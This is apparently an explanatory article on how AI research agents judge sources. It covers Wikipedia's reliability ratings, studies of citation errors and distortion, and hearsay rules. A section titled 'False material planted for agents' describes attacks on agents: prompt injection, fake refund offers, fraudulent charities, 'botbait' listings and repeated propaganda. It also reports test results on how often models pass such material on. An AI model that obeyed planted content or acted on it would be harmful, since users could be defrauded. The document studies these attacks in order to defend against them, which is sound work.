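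The EBU study measures the share of answers, rather than claims, that have a significant issue, which makes rare problems look common. If every answer contained eight claims and each claim independently had a 7% chance of a significant issue, about 44% of answers would have at least one, close to the EBU's figure of 45%.

Scores also depend heavily on what material the judge sees. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's score more than doubled when the researchers considered the full guideline sections instead of only its quotations. That test is one of the few to include such a recent model. The newest system in the other audits is Grok-4.3, from May 2026, so those audits cannot show whether later models cite web pages more reliably.

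A developer choosing between agents should therefore test them on the same few dozen questions from the intended use, rather than compare scores from different audits. People who don't know which agent wrote which answer would then check a random sample of claims against the full cited pages. With 200 claims from each agent, the margin of error on each score would be about seven percentage points, and somewhat wider if errors cluster in particular answers. That is precise enough to distinguish an agent that scores 77% from one that scores 48%, but not from one that scores 72%.

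## How can an agent tell whether a source is reliable?

A page can support an agent's claim word for word and still give the reader little reason to believe it. Suppose an agent writes that a herbal tea lowers blood pressure and cites the tea company's website, where the company makes that claim. The citation has perfect recall and precision, because neither measure depends on who published the page or why.

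### Reliable for which claim?

A source's reliability depends on the claim. For example, a tea company's website is a good source for the price of its tea but a poor one for the tea's medical effects, which the company has a financial reason to exaggerate.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy lists four things that editors may mean by "source": the work, its author, the publication it appeared in, and the publisher. Any of them can affect reliability. A heart specialist's personal blog has an expert author but no editor. A comedian's column about tea in a respected newspaper has a good publisher, but it isn't a reliable source on blood pressure. An agent that looks only at the web address learns something about the publisher, but little about the author or the kind of article.

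Editors prefer publishers that have a professional system for checking facts and arguments. They distrust sources with a poor record of checking facts, no meaningful editorial oversight or an apparent conflict of interest. They may accept an expert's self-published work if independent publishers have already published that person's work in the same field.

An agent can look for some of these signs itself, such as named editors, a corrections page or a note that an advertiser paid for the article. But a fraudster can add editors' names and a few corrections to a website in an afternoon. Other publications' coverage of the publisher is harder to fake, so the agent should search for that as well.

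The policy requires multiple high-quality sources for exceptional claims. Warning signs include a surprising claim that mainstream sources have not covered, a remark that seems out of character for the person who supposedly made it, and a claim that contradicts the prevailing expert view, especially if its supporters allege a conspiracy to silence them.

A simple calculation shows why one good source may be enough for an ordinary claim but not for an exceptional one. Suppose a newspaper is 20 times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. Each report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 20:

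odds after the report = 20 × odds before the report

| Probability before any report | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99% |

One report is convincing if the claim started with a 50% chance of being true, but a claim that started at 1% is still probably false after one report. The later columns assume that the newspapers' errors are independent. That assumption would fail if all three had reprinted the same story.

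The agent also has to estimate the starting probability. It could easily get this wrong for recent news, because an election result that nobody predicted before the agent's training ended may look exceptional even though it is now common knowledge. An agent should therefore search before it treats a surprising claim as unlikely.

### Wikipedia's list of perennial sources

Wikipedia's editors used to have the same arguments about the same publications again and again. In 2018 they began to summarise the outcomes in a table, Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. These were its categories in May 2024:

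| Category | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors trust the source in its areas of expertise | Agence France-Presse |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or trust the source only in some circumstances | Anadolu Agency, on general topics |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally find a better source | AlterNet |
| Deprecated | Editors have agreed to prohibit most uses | Al Mayadeen |
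| Blacklisted | Software blocks new links, usually because of spam | City-Data |

A source normally qualifies for the list after two significant discussions, or after one formal request for comment on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum. A noticeboard discussion can count as significant with only two participants, so some ratings may reflect the views of a few people, while others follow long debates among more than a hundred editors. Each entry links to the discussions behind it, so readers can see how strong the agreement was.

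The first source that Wikipedia editors deprecated was the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, in 2017. They cited its reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", according to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources. A deprecated source can still support uncontroversial statements about itself. An editor who tries to cite one may see a warning but can dismiss it.

The list can rate the same publisher differently depending on the topic, the type of content and when an article appeared. Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state-run news agency, has a lower rating for controversial topics and international politics than for other subjects. Amazon is an acceptable source for a book's release date, but its user reviews are not acceptable for anything. Editors consider the technology site CNET generally reliable before October 2020 but generally unreliable from November 2022,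 after it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

Many excellent publications aren't on the list because nobody has seriously questioned them, while others are missing because they are obviously bad or too obscure. A developer who turned the list into a yes-or-no lookup for web addresses would lose most of these distinctions. An agent needs to match an entry to the topic, date and kind of article, and to treat a missing publisher as unknown rather than unreliable.

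### Which sources agents prefer

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein, 2024) was an early test of how language models choose between conflicting web pages. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people tend to value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

More recent models do take the source of information into account. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by giving them conflicting information from invented sources. Inventing the sources kept the models' opinions of particular newspapers or agencies from affecting the results. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media.

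However, repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the models' preference for the more credible one. Schuster also developed a method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. This helps, but the models were still responding to descriptions of the sources, and anyone can describe a website as a newspaper. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which also measures how models respond to conflicting evidence, warns that sensitivity to such cues does not guarantee trustworthy judgment. Someone who knew which cues a model responds to could steer it with misleading source descriptions.

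On the real web, a search engine selects sources before the agent sees any. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post, dominated the results on both platforms and ranked highly on DeepSeek, but did not appear in Claude's. The Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from the others. Two agents with equally good judgment could therefore reach different conclusions because their search engines returned different sources.

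Using Tranco, a ranking of the web's most popular domains, Amani and colleagues found that the pages agents cited came from higher-ranked websites than their search results as a whole. A popularity ranking doesn't measure authority, although the researchers describe these websites as "more authoritative". Reddit is one of the most visited websites in the world, while a country's official drug register may have few visitors. Favouring popular websites probably does exclude some new scam sites, but an agent that relied on popularity would often miss the best source for a specialised claim.

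### Ratings, procedures and checks

Developers can help an agent judge sources better in several ways. The one that needs the fewest resources is a table of fixed publisher ratings. Looking up a rating takes almost no time, gives the same result every day, and isn't affected by how persuasive a web page is.

A developer could use ratings from Wikipedia or a specialist company, but the companies' ratings need checking too. According to Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, editors questioned the methodology of Ad Fontes Media's Media Bias Chart and agreed not to use it as evidence of a publication's politics or reliability. They reached no consensus on AllSides, which rates media bias. Experts had carefully reviewed some of its ratings, while others depended on user surveys. A bias rating also can't replace a reliability rating, since a partisan newspaper can report a vote count correctly.

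Even an accurate rating would not have caught the misprint in the bridge example, because the newspaper deserved its good reputation.

A written procedure is more flexible. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn two public guides by the fact-checkers of Agence France-Presse, a French news agency, into instructions for an agent. The instructions consist of a short main file and ten reference files on subjects such as checking quotations, tracing statistics and deciding when there is enough evidence. The agent chooses which files to read at each step. One file contains a checklist for evaluating sources and a four-tier reliability hierarchy, though the paper does not list the tiers.

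The researchers added these instructions to an existing fact-checking system and tested it on 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The agent had to label each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or misleading because of conflicting or selective evidence. It searched a fixed collection of documents that contained the relevant evidence and many distractions. A second test used 199 claims and the open web, with only pages published before each claim. These are the shares of claims that each model labelled correctly:

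| Model | AVeriTeC, without instructions | AVeriTeC, with instructions | Open web, without instructions | Open web, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 74.2% | 39.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 56.4% | 62.9% |

The instructions helped every model, although Qwen's gain on AVeriTeC was too small to rule out chance. With them, GPT-4o gave about 20 more correct labels on AVeriTeC. Giving the models the news agency's original guides instead raised accuracy much less, by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o mini. These guides mix broad principles with advice for human journalists, which may be why the models made less use of them.

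These results are only weak evidence for the four-tier hierarchy. Chen and colleagues did not test the hierarchy separately, and most of the improvement came from using the instructions when searching for evidence rather than when reaching a verdict. The agent may have benefited mainly from choosing better things to search for.

The instructions also made the agent stricter, with mixed results. When checking a claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas, it found a speech by the president giving this figure for 2020 and a later report giving 53.52% for 2022. The agent decided that it lacked enough evidence because it had no statistics for the exact year, but the dataset labels the claim as supported. For a sourcing rule, this may be the better kind of mistake, since the agent could still have reported both figures with their dates. The instructions also raised GPT-4o's cost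 from about 1 cent to 7 cents per claim, mostly because the model read much more text.

A third method is to check the claim itself against other evidence. An agent that did this for the bridge would have searched for the official survey, however good the newspaper's reputation. This is the only one of these methods that can catch a reliable source's mistakes or confirm that an obscure source is right. It also takes the most work, and often there is no other evidence to find. Schlichtkrull (2025) reports in *Attacks by Content* that the best fact-checking systems at the time judged only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly.

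An agent can combine these methods. Suppose a new local website reports that a clinic has closed. Nobody has rated the website, so ratings won't help. Following a procedure, the agent might find out who runs the website and whether the reporter spoke to the clinic. It could also check the health authority's register. An agent that is only compiling local news might reasonably just name the website as its source, but if a patient is about to travel to the clinic, the agent should check the register or suggest phoning first.

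### False material planted for agents

Signs of reliability become less useful once people imitate them. Some websites exist to deceive human readers, and their owners can also target agents that read pages on a user's behalf.

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent with only a false statement, which Schlichtkrull calls an "attack by content". For example, a ticket website might falsely offer to refund 90% of the price after three days, which would give an agent looking for cheap flights a good reason to buy there. This differs from prompt injection, a well-known attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, such as an order to transfer money, and the agent obeys them. A filter that looks for hidden commands will miss the false offer because it contains none.

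To measure the danger, he wrote 60 scenarios with the help of a language model, ten in each of six areas, including health, politics and fraudulent charities. In each scenario, a research agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. He tested 19 models with the document alone, then with a sentence refuting it, with a critical description of its source, and with both:

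| What the model saw | Share of misleading documents passed on, average of 19 models |
|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% |
| The document and a fact-check | 39% |
| The document and a warning about its source | 15% |
| The document, a fact-check and a warning | 5% |

Without help, even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, relayed 62% of the documents. It rejected every misleading health document but accepted every fraudulent charity. Across all the models, 189 of 190 decisions on charities favored the fraudster. Agents may also have particular trouble with fake charities outside the laboratory, because people often donate right after a disaster, before anyone has published reliable information about who is collecting the money.

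The warnings about sources worked better than the fact-checks, which suggests that these models could use information about reliability when given it. But Schlichtkrull wrote the warnings himself. An agent on the open web would have to find such information on its own, and an attacker could plant favorable reviews of an unreliable source.

All 60 documents were also misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Some of the improvement may reflect general suspicion, which is a problem because most documents are honest. If 100 out of 1,000 documents were planted, an agent that rejected 95% of those and 10% of the others would reject 95 planted documents and 90 honest ones. Developers should include honest documents from unfamiliar publishers in such tests and count how many the agent rejects.

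Some people already write false pages to deceive machines. Sellers on online marketplaces have posted fake listings that tell human buyers not to buy, so that only automated buyers fall for them. Schlichtkrull expects this "botbait" to spread as more people use agents, partly because people may feel less guilty about deceiving software.

Propagandists can also publish the same story on many websites at once. Schuster's finding about repetition suggests this could work even if none of the websites looks respectable. Good ratings offer some protection, but only where someone applies them. In 2022, the European Union's East StratCom Task Force, which tracks Russian disinformation, reported that five other language editions of Wikipedia, including the Arabic and Spanish ones, cited pro-Russian disinformation websites that English Wikipedia had blacklisted. An agent should therefore remove duplicates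 of a story before weighing the evidence for and against it, and should apply a warning about a publisher to its pages in other languages.

Because these defences will sometimes fail, an agent should not be able to make a payment or take another irreversible step based on a single unfamiliar page. Schlichtkrull also advises caution about giving agents access to risky actions, even with fact-checking.

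### Whose judgment do the ratings reflect?

The people who rate sources may share blind spots. Conservative critics in the United States have accused Wikipedia's editors of blacklisting right-wing publications. In 2024, the editors decided that the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision.

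Automated systems can inherit less visible biases. Schlichtkrull cites a 2019 study in which journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible than those from female sources, and thinks this bias has probably entered the datasets for automated fact-checking.

Small and non-English publishers have a further disadvantage, because raters are less likely to have heard of them. A two-person newspaper in rural Peru may be the best source on its town council and have no rating anywhere. If a developer lets an agent cite only well-rated publishers, the agent will ignore that newspaper.

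Defenders of ratings can reply that an agent without them would not be neutral, because it would still favour whatever its search engine returned and, judging by the results from Amani and colleagues, the most popular websites among those. Small publishers do badly under that system too, and have nobody to appeal to. But Wikipedia's discussions are public, and anyone with new evidence can start another. The 2024 decision also applied to only one topic, and editors continued to treat the organisation as generally reliable on extremism in the United States.

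One political side or country may have more poorly rated publishers because its publishers make more things up, so the difference alone doesn't show that the ratings are biased. To test for bias, someone would have to fact-check a sample of articles from each group and see whether publishers with similar error rates had received similar ratings. The fact-checkers could share the raters' prejudices, so it would be sensible to include people who disagree about politics and who know the countries concerned.

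These replies support using ratings as one piece of evidence, but not a rule that an agent may cite only highly rated publishers. An agent should be able to cite the Peruvian newspaper for what the council decided, say that it is a small local publication, and look for the council's minutes if much depends on the answer.

English Wikipedia's verifiability policy gives preference to English sources when they are available and equally good, because its readers can check them more easily. An agent that cites a source in another language can help readers check it by quoting the original sentence next to a translation. The agent should also search in the local language, because it can't assess local newspapers that its search doesn't find.

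## Can a secondary source stand in for the evidence behind it?

When a newspaper reports a town council's decision, the original record is usually in the council's minutes. An agent could cite either. The newspaper is probably easier to find and may explain why the vote mattered, but its reporter could have misunderstood the motion. Agents face the same choice with almost every study, statistic and speech they mention.

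### What a good review adds

Wikipedia's editors build articles mainly from secondary sources, and doctors often rely on systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers use a method they set out in advance to search for every study of a question, then weigh the results together.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, examined how often medical articles misreport the works they cite. Researchers in this area use "quotation" for any claim with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words. They screened 5,094 database records, added the studies from an earlier edition of their review, and ended up with 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. Two people independently searched the literature, extracted the data and rated each study's risk of bias.

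The combined estimate from the 46 studies was that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way. An agent that had read only one of those studies could have gotten a very different number. The researchers calculated that another study of the same kind could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

The review also corrects a mistake that a lone reader would probably miss. Its earlier edition, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the error rate at 25.4%. That was too high because articles often cite the same work more than once, and many of the underlying studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references instead of the number of quotations. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, allowed for this and got 14.5%. When Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing numbers of quotations and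 recalculated their 2015 result, it fell to 17.0%. They also looked directly for a trend over time and found no improvement, but a reader comparing only the published figures from the two editions might conclude that medical authors had become much more careful.

These advantages come from the method, which many reviews don't use. In a narrative review, an expert chooses which studies to discuss. The expert may explain the field well, but readers can't tell whether he or she looked for contrary evidence.

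### How a guess about spinach became a fact

Retelling can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *Academic urban legends* (Rekdal, 2014) traces a story about spinach that many scientists have repeated. In 1995, K. Sune Larsson wrote in the *Journal of Internal Medicine* that a misplaced decimal point had made spinach's iron content look ten times too high, so people wrongly believed it was rich in iron. His article, which was about how poor citation spreads false data, cited a 1981 *British Medical Journal* article by T. J. Hamblin for the story.

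Rekdal looked up Hamblin's article and found that Larsson had changed the story. Larsson dated the myth to the 1930s, but Hamblin had put the error in the 1890s and its discovery, by German chemists, in the 1930s. More seriously, Hamblin did not name the chemists or give any reference.

Another researcher, Arnold Bender, had suggested in the 1970s that there "appears to have been" a decimal error. Rekdal thinks Hamblin heard this from somebody and accidentally presented the suggestion as a fact, which then gained credibility from the journal that printed it. In 1982, Bender himself stated the error as a fact and dated it two decades earlier than Hamblin had.

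Nobody has found the misplaced decimal point. The story was right that spinach has no more iron than other green vegetables, but it introduced a new misconception about why people thought otherwise. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), the criminologist Mike Sutton did much of the research. He argued that the inflated figures had other causes, such as confusion between fresh and dried spinach. *The wrong old narrative*, an archived blog post by another researcher who investigated the story, suggests that Bender's idea came from a 1939 article in *Science*, which contained a real decimal error about the iron in dried peas and beans. Bender may have misremembered the vegetable.

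An agent could repeat this story while following every rule described so far. Both journals have excellent reputations, and Hamblin's article states that a decimal error led to a tenfold overestimate, so a checker would find that it directly supports the claim. To discover the problem, the agent would have to open Hamblin's article and ask what evidence he had. Following a citation back one step is therefore not enough if the cited document only retells the story.

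Authors can also hide their reliance on a secondary source by copying its reference to the original without ever opening the original. Rekdal calls this "citation plagiarism", and Slate's *Bad Footnotes Can Be Deadly* (2017) explains that it is harmful because any distortion introduced along the way appears to come from the original. Slate's example is a single paragraph about opioids by Porter and Jick, which later authors called an "extensive study" and then a "landmark" one.

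### How much a retelling loses

Suppose that each retelling keeps a claim intact with probability 0.9. After three retellings, the probability that the claim is still intact is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

After seven steps, it is below one half. This assumes that each writer relies only on the previous one, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that nobody restores what an earlier writer lost. An agent that goes back to the original skips all the earlier steps, though it can still make its own mistakes.

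The figures from Baethge and Jergas suggest that 0.9 is about right for a single step. If 16.9% of quotations contain an error, a claim has a 57% chance of surviving three steps. About half of those errors were minor, however. One author, for example, wrote "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Major errors, which seriously misrepresented the source, appeared in 8.0% of quotations. Some authors, for example, made strong claims about Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it. If only major errors are counted, 78% of claims would survive three steps.

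The total also includes quotations that many researchers count as errors only because the author cited a review instead of the original study. These made up about 5% of quotations in the studies that counted them. Readers who accept a good review as a source would put the error rate somewhat lower.

Mistakes that are independent in the calculation may all point the same way in real life, because several people in the chain want an exciting story. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article. For example, a paper might report that wine drinkers have higher cancer rates, while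 the press release announces that wine increases the risk of cancer.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, when the press release had it | News stories with it, when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

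Judging by the number of stories in each group, about three-quarters of the news stories with exaggerated advice followed a press release that already exaggerated it. An agent that checked one of these stories against the press release would therefore usually find that the two agreed. It would have to compare the story with the journal article to notice the exaggeration, and even then it would miss any exaggeration in the article itself.

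The study was observational, so it does not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt everyone who writes about them to exaggerate. The universities' press releases may also have become more accurate since. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share of press releases that overstated causes fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published their results. However, the margins of error overlap, and news stories were still more likely to contain overstatements when the press releases did.

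### When a whole literature repeats itself

Each of the errors above could have been one author's carelessness. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) showed how citations can distort the picture across a whole field. Greenberg, a neurologist, studied a belief held by many researchers about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. They thought that patients' muscles produced β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damaged the muscles. He collected all 242 English-language papers on the subject from PubMed, an index of medical research, and mapped the 675 citations used to support statements about it.

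Four papers with original data supported the belief, all from the same laboratory. Another six contained data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten. Three of the neglected papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Nobody published a rebuttal of the neglected papers, and most authors did not mention them.

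Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. About 95% of them ran through four review articles by one research group, compared with 8% for four papers chosen at random. Other authors cited these reviews as support for the belief, although the reviews contained no new data on whether it was true.

Some authors misreported the papers they cited. One study found neither β amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and found the precursor in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirmation. Another paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later author cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first.

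Reading original papers instead of reviews would not be enough to avoid this problem. An agent that opened one of the four popular originals would have got the same one-sided impression as one that read the reviews. It needed a search that would find all ten papers, which is what a systematic review is supposed to do. Greenberg's results are therefore strong evidence against relying on narrative reviews by people with a stake in the answer, but much weaker evidence against relying on systematic reviews.

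His study covers only one belief and does not show that it was false, but researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports on a network of 72 studies about lung surgery for patients whose bowel cancer had spread. The article that questioned whether the surgery worked received only two citations in the network. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from this chemical, used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none.

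A more recent case concerns two statistics that many scientists and policymakers use: irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) collected 3,693 documents that gave one of these figures or were cited as support for it. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited as support contained original data.

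| Where the citation paths ended | 40% of crops | 70% of water |
|---|---|---|
| A document that does not contain the claim | 40% | 30% |
| A document that makes the claim without data or a source | 40% | 30% |

Authors had cited a 2014 United Nations report at least six times for the 40% figure, which the report does not contain. Others had changed a figure's meaning, for example by writing that irrigation *consumes* 70% of the water when their source described withdrawals, part of which flows back into rivers and aquifers.

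When retelling claims, authors turned a hedged statement into a firm one in 9% of the citation paths and a firm statement into a hedged one in about 8%. An agent should therefore check hedged claims as carefully as confident ones, since either may have come from a careless retelling.

Puy and colleagues then estimated both shares from the available datasets and models. Judging by wheat and maize, irrigation's share of crops could be anywhere from 18% to 50%, while its share of water withdrawals could be from 45% to 90%. So the familiar figures could be roughly right, though nobody could have known this from the footnotes. Even the most cited source, a United Nations database called Aquastat, only weakly supports the 40%, because its figures on irrigated grain cover just 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas. An agent that traced the claim this far should report the range, or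 say which countries the data cover.

### Five articles may be one source

A claim that appears in many places looks well established, but the number of places matters less than how many of them had their own evidence. Suppose that a study has a 30% chance of being wrong, and that five news articles report it accurately. The chance that all five articles are wrong is still 30%, because they are all wrong if the study is. If five independent studies had each had a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were wrong would have been:

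0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

This is the chance before anyone sees the results. Once an agent knows that the five studies gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question, either all five are right (which had a probability of 0.7⁵, about 16.8%) or all five are wrong (0.3⁵, about 0.24%). If both answers seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the shared answer is wrong is 0.24 / (0.24 + 16.8), or about 1.4%. If the five articles trace back to two independent studies that agree, the same calculation gives about 16%.

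In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), an essay on how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a follower who believes whatever a guru says, true or false. The follower's agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, because the follower would have agreed anyway. A second opinion that isn't fully independent still adds some evidence if its holder would have been more likely to agree with the first person when that person was right than when that person was wrong.

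A news website that automatically republishes an agency's story is like Goldman's follower. A story about a study adds some evidence of its own if the reporter read the study, showed it to an outside statistician and would have dropped the story if the statistician had objected. Original studies are not always independent of each other either. Two of the four supportive papers in Greenberg's network probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

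An agent should therefore group its sources by origin before counting them. Shared wording, the same unusual mistake or a reference to the same dataset can reveal a common origin. In the spinach case, any article that repeats Larsson's dates instead of Hamblin's probably got them from Larsson or one of his readers. The same caution applies to asking several language models the same question. Models share much of their training text, so five of them may agree because they all learned the same error.

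In a circular citation, a source has drawn on the text that now cites it. Suppose someone adds to a Wikipedia article, without a source, that a bridge is 421 metres long. A journalist copies the figure into a newspaper article. An editor who notices the missing citation then adds the newspaper article as a reference. The two texts agree, but nobody has measured the bridge. To help prevent this, Wikipedia's verifiability policy instructs editors not to cite publications that rely on Wikipedia.

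Agents could make such circles more common, because they can publish unsourced figures quickly and may later find copies of them in a search. The best defence is to check dates. If the claim was in the Wikipedia article before the newspaper printed it, and the newspaper gives no source, the agent should not count the newspaper as support. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every article, so an agent can see when a sentence first appeared. Many other websites change their pages without leaving a record, so the agent may have to look for a source that explains how somebody obtained the figure.

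### Second-hand evidence in court

Courts have dealt with second-hand evidence for centuries, and their rules offer a model for agents. In the United States, the Federal Rules of Evidence generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. If a witness testifies that "my neighbour told me the lorry jumped the red light", the other side cannot question the neighbour about where she was standing or how well she could see.

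The rules have many exceptions. Courts can accept routine business records, because staff have a reason to keep them accurate and usually had no lawsuit in mind when they wrote them. They can also accept many public records and some statements by people who have since died. Under an exception for secondary literature, a lawyer can have a passage from a textbook or journal read aloud as evidence if someone has established that the work is a reliable authority and an expert witness is there to discuss it.

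When one second-hand statement contains another, each needs its own exception to the hearsay rule. A police report may qualify as a public record, but that alone does not allow a bystander's remark in it to be used as proof of what the bystander saw. An agent could treat the spinach story the same way. Larsson's article is good evidence of what Larsson thought Hamblin had written, but the agent would need separate grounds for trusting Hamblin about the German chemists.

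Under a related rule for documents, a party who wants to prove what a contract says normally has to produce the contract instead of describing it from memory. A photocopy will usually do unless there is a genuine dispute about its authenticity. If the original is lost, the court can accept other evidence of its contents, unless the party destroyed it in bad faith. A party can also summarise records that are too long to examine conveniently in court, but must let the other side see the originals.

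Agents do not need to be as strict as a court. A person choosing a restaurant can accept a risk that would be unacceptable in a criminal trial. Court rules are still a useful model because they make the original the default, allow substitutes for stated reasons, and keep the original available to anyone who wants to check. Courts also rely on an opposing lawyer to challenge weak evidence. An agent's user may have nobody to do this, so the agent should say when its evidence is second-hand.

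### Which source for which claim

Whether a secondary source is good enough depends mostly on what the agent wants to say:

| Type of claim | Best source | What a retelling can lose |
|---|---|---|
| What someone said or wrote | The recording, transcript or full text | The words before and after the quotation |
| A figure | The dataset or report that produced it | The date, the area covered and what exactly was measured |
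| What a law requires | The official text now in force, with any court rulings that interpret it | Exceptions and definitions |
| What a single study found | The study itself | Who took part, how large the effect was and how certain it is |
| What the research as a whole shows | A recent systematic review | Studies that point the other way |

An agent should go to the original for a claim about what one record contains, and to a review for a claim about what many records show together. For example, it should check the trial itself before writing "A trial of 200 people found that the tea lowered blood pressure," but it should find a review of the trials before writing "The tea lowers blood pressure." If it has found only one trial and no review, it should report only what that trial found.

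This also helps with the conflict between Wikipedia's general preference for secondary sources and its preference for citing an original work for that work's own contents. Editors can cite a study for its result and a review for what the result means for the field.

A review is the original source for its combined results. Baethge and Jergas calculated the 16.9% error rate themselves, so an agent should cite their review for it. The example of the 42 abscesses comes from a study they describe, so an agent that wants to use it should open that study. The reference lists of good reviews can also lead an agent to original sources that its own search missed.

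Tracing every claim to its origin would take too long for many tasks. An agent writing a short note about a company's history could reasonably rely on a good newspaper for the founding date. It should trace a claim further if much depends on it, if it is surprisingly neat or memorable, or if sources give different versions of it. All three would have been good reasons to look into the spinach story.

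The audits described earlier do not show how well agents trace claims back to the original evidence. Most of them check only whether the cited page supports the claim, so an agent that cites an exaggerated press release for an exaggerated claim passes. The Tow Center's test, in which AI search tools mostly failed to identify the article an excerpt came from, was closer to measuring this skill. But those tools are now old, and finding an article from an excerpt is easier than following a claim through several retellings. A developer could test agents on claims that researchers have already traced, such as the irrigation figures, and count how often the agent finds the original data or correctly reports that there are none.

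### When the agent cannot read the original

Some originals are out of print, lost or behind a paywall. Puy and colleagues set out to trace every path but could not access the documents at the end of 11% of them. An agent that meets a paywall can look for a free copy in a university's archive or ask whether its user has a subscription. If it can read only the abstract, it can cite the paper for what the abstract states, but not for details that might be in the rest.

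If none of this works, the agent can cite the secondary source and name both works, as in "Hamblin, cited in Larsson". The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016) treats this as legitimate when the original is difficult or impossible to obtain. When the original is freely available online, as Hamblin's article is, this form of citation is still honest but may be a sign of laziness. Citing only Hamblin without having opened his article would be what the guide calls "an academic lie", and citing only Larsson would hide that he was passing on someone else's claim.

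Developers can prevent the last of these with the same kind of software that rejects invented references, as long as it lets the agent cite a document it hasn't opened when the citation is marked as second-hand. The software should also record whether the agent saw the full text or only the abstract. People who copy a reference from someone else's article usually leave no such record, so agents could become more trustworthy than human authors in this respect.

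Other originals are available but too technical for the reader or the agent. For example, Sumner and colleagues report an odds ratio of 56 for exaggerated claims about humans in news stories when the press release made similar claims. An agent might write that these stories were 56 times as likely to exaggerate. But 86% of them exaggerated, compared with about 10% of the other stories, so they were only about nine times as likely to do so. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so they rise much faster than the chance itself when an outcome is common.

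A clear explanation by a statistician could prevent this mistake. The agent can then cite the study for the numbers and the explanation for how to read them. If it still isn't sure what a result means, it should report the plainest figures in the paper, here the two percentages, without interpreting them.

### AI summaries as sources

A search engine's AI-written overview or another agent's report is usually a poor secondary source. A systematic review has named authors who describe their method and whose reputations suffer if they get it wrong. An AI summary may combine several pages without showing which one each statement came from, and the user may get a different text by asking again. The audits of research agents' citations also found that the cited pages often don't support the agents' claims. An agent that cites such a report without opening its sources adds another retelling between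 its claim and the original evidence, and there may already be several.

An agent can still use the summary to find sources. If the overview states that a drug causes headaches and links to a clinical trial, the agent should open the trial and cite that. News organisations are developing their own AI rules, as CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) describes, and at least one makes a similar distinction. The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, has a *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (last updated July 2026) that lets reporters use AI as a search engine but not to shape their ideas or writing.

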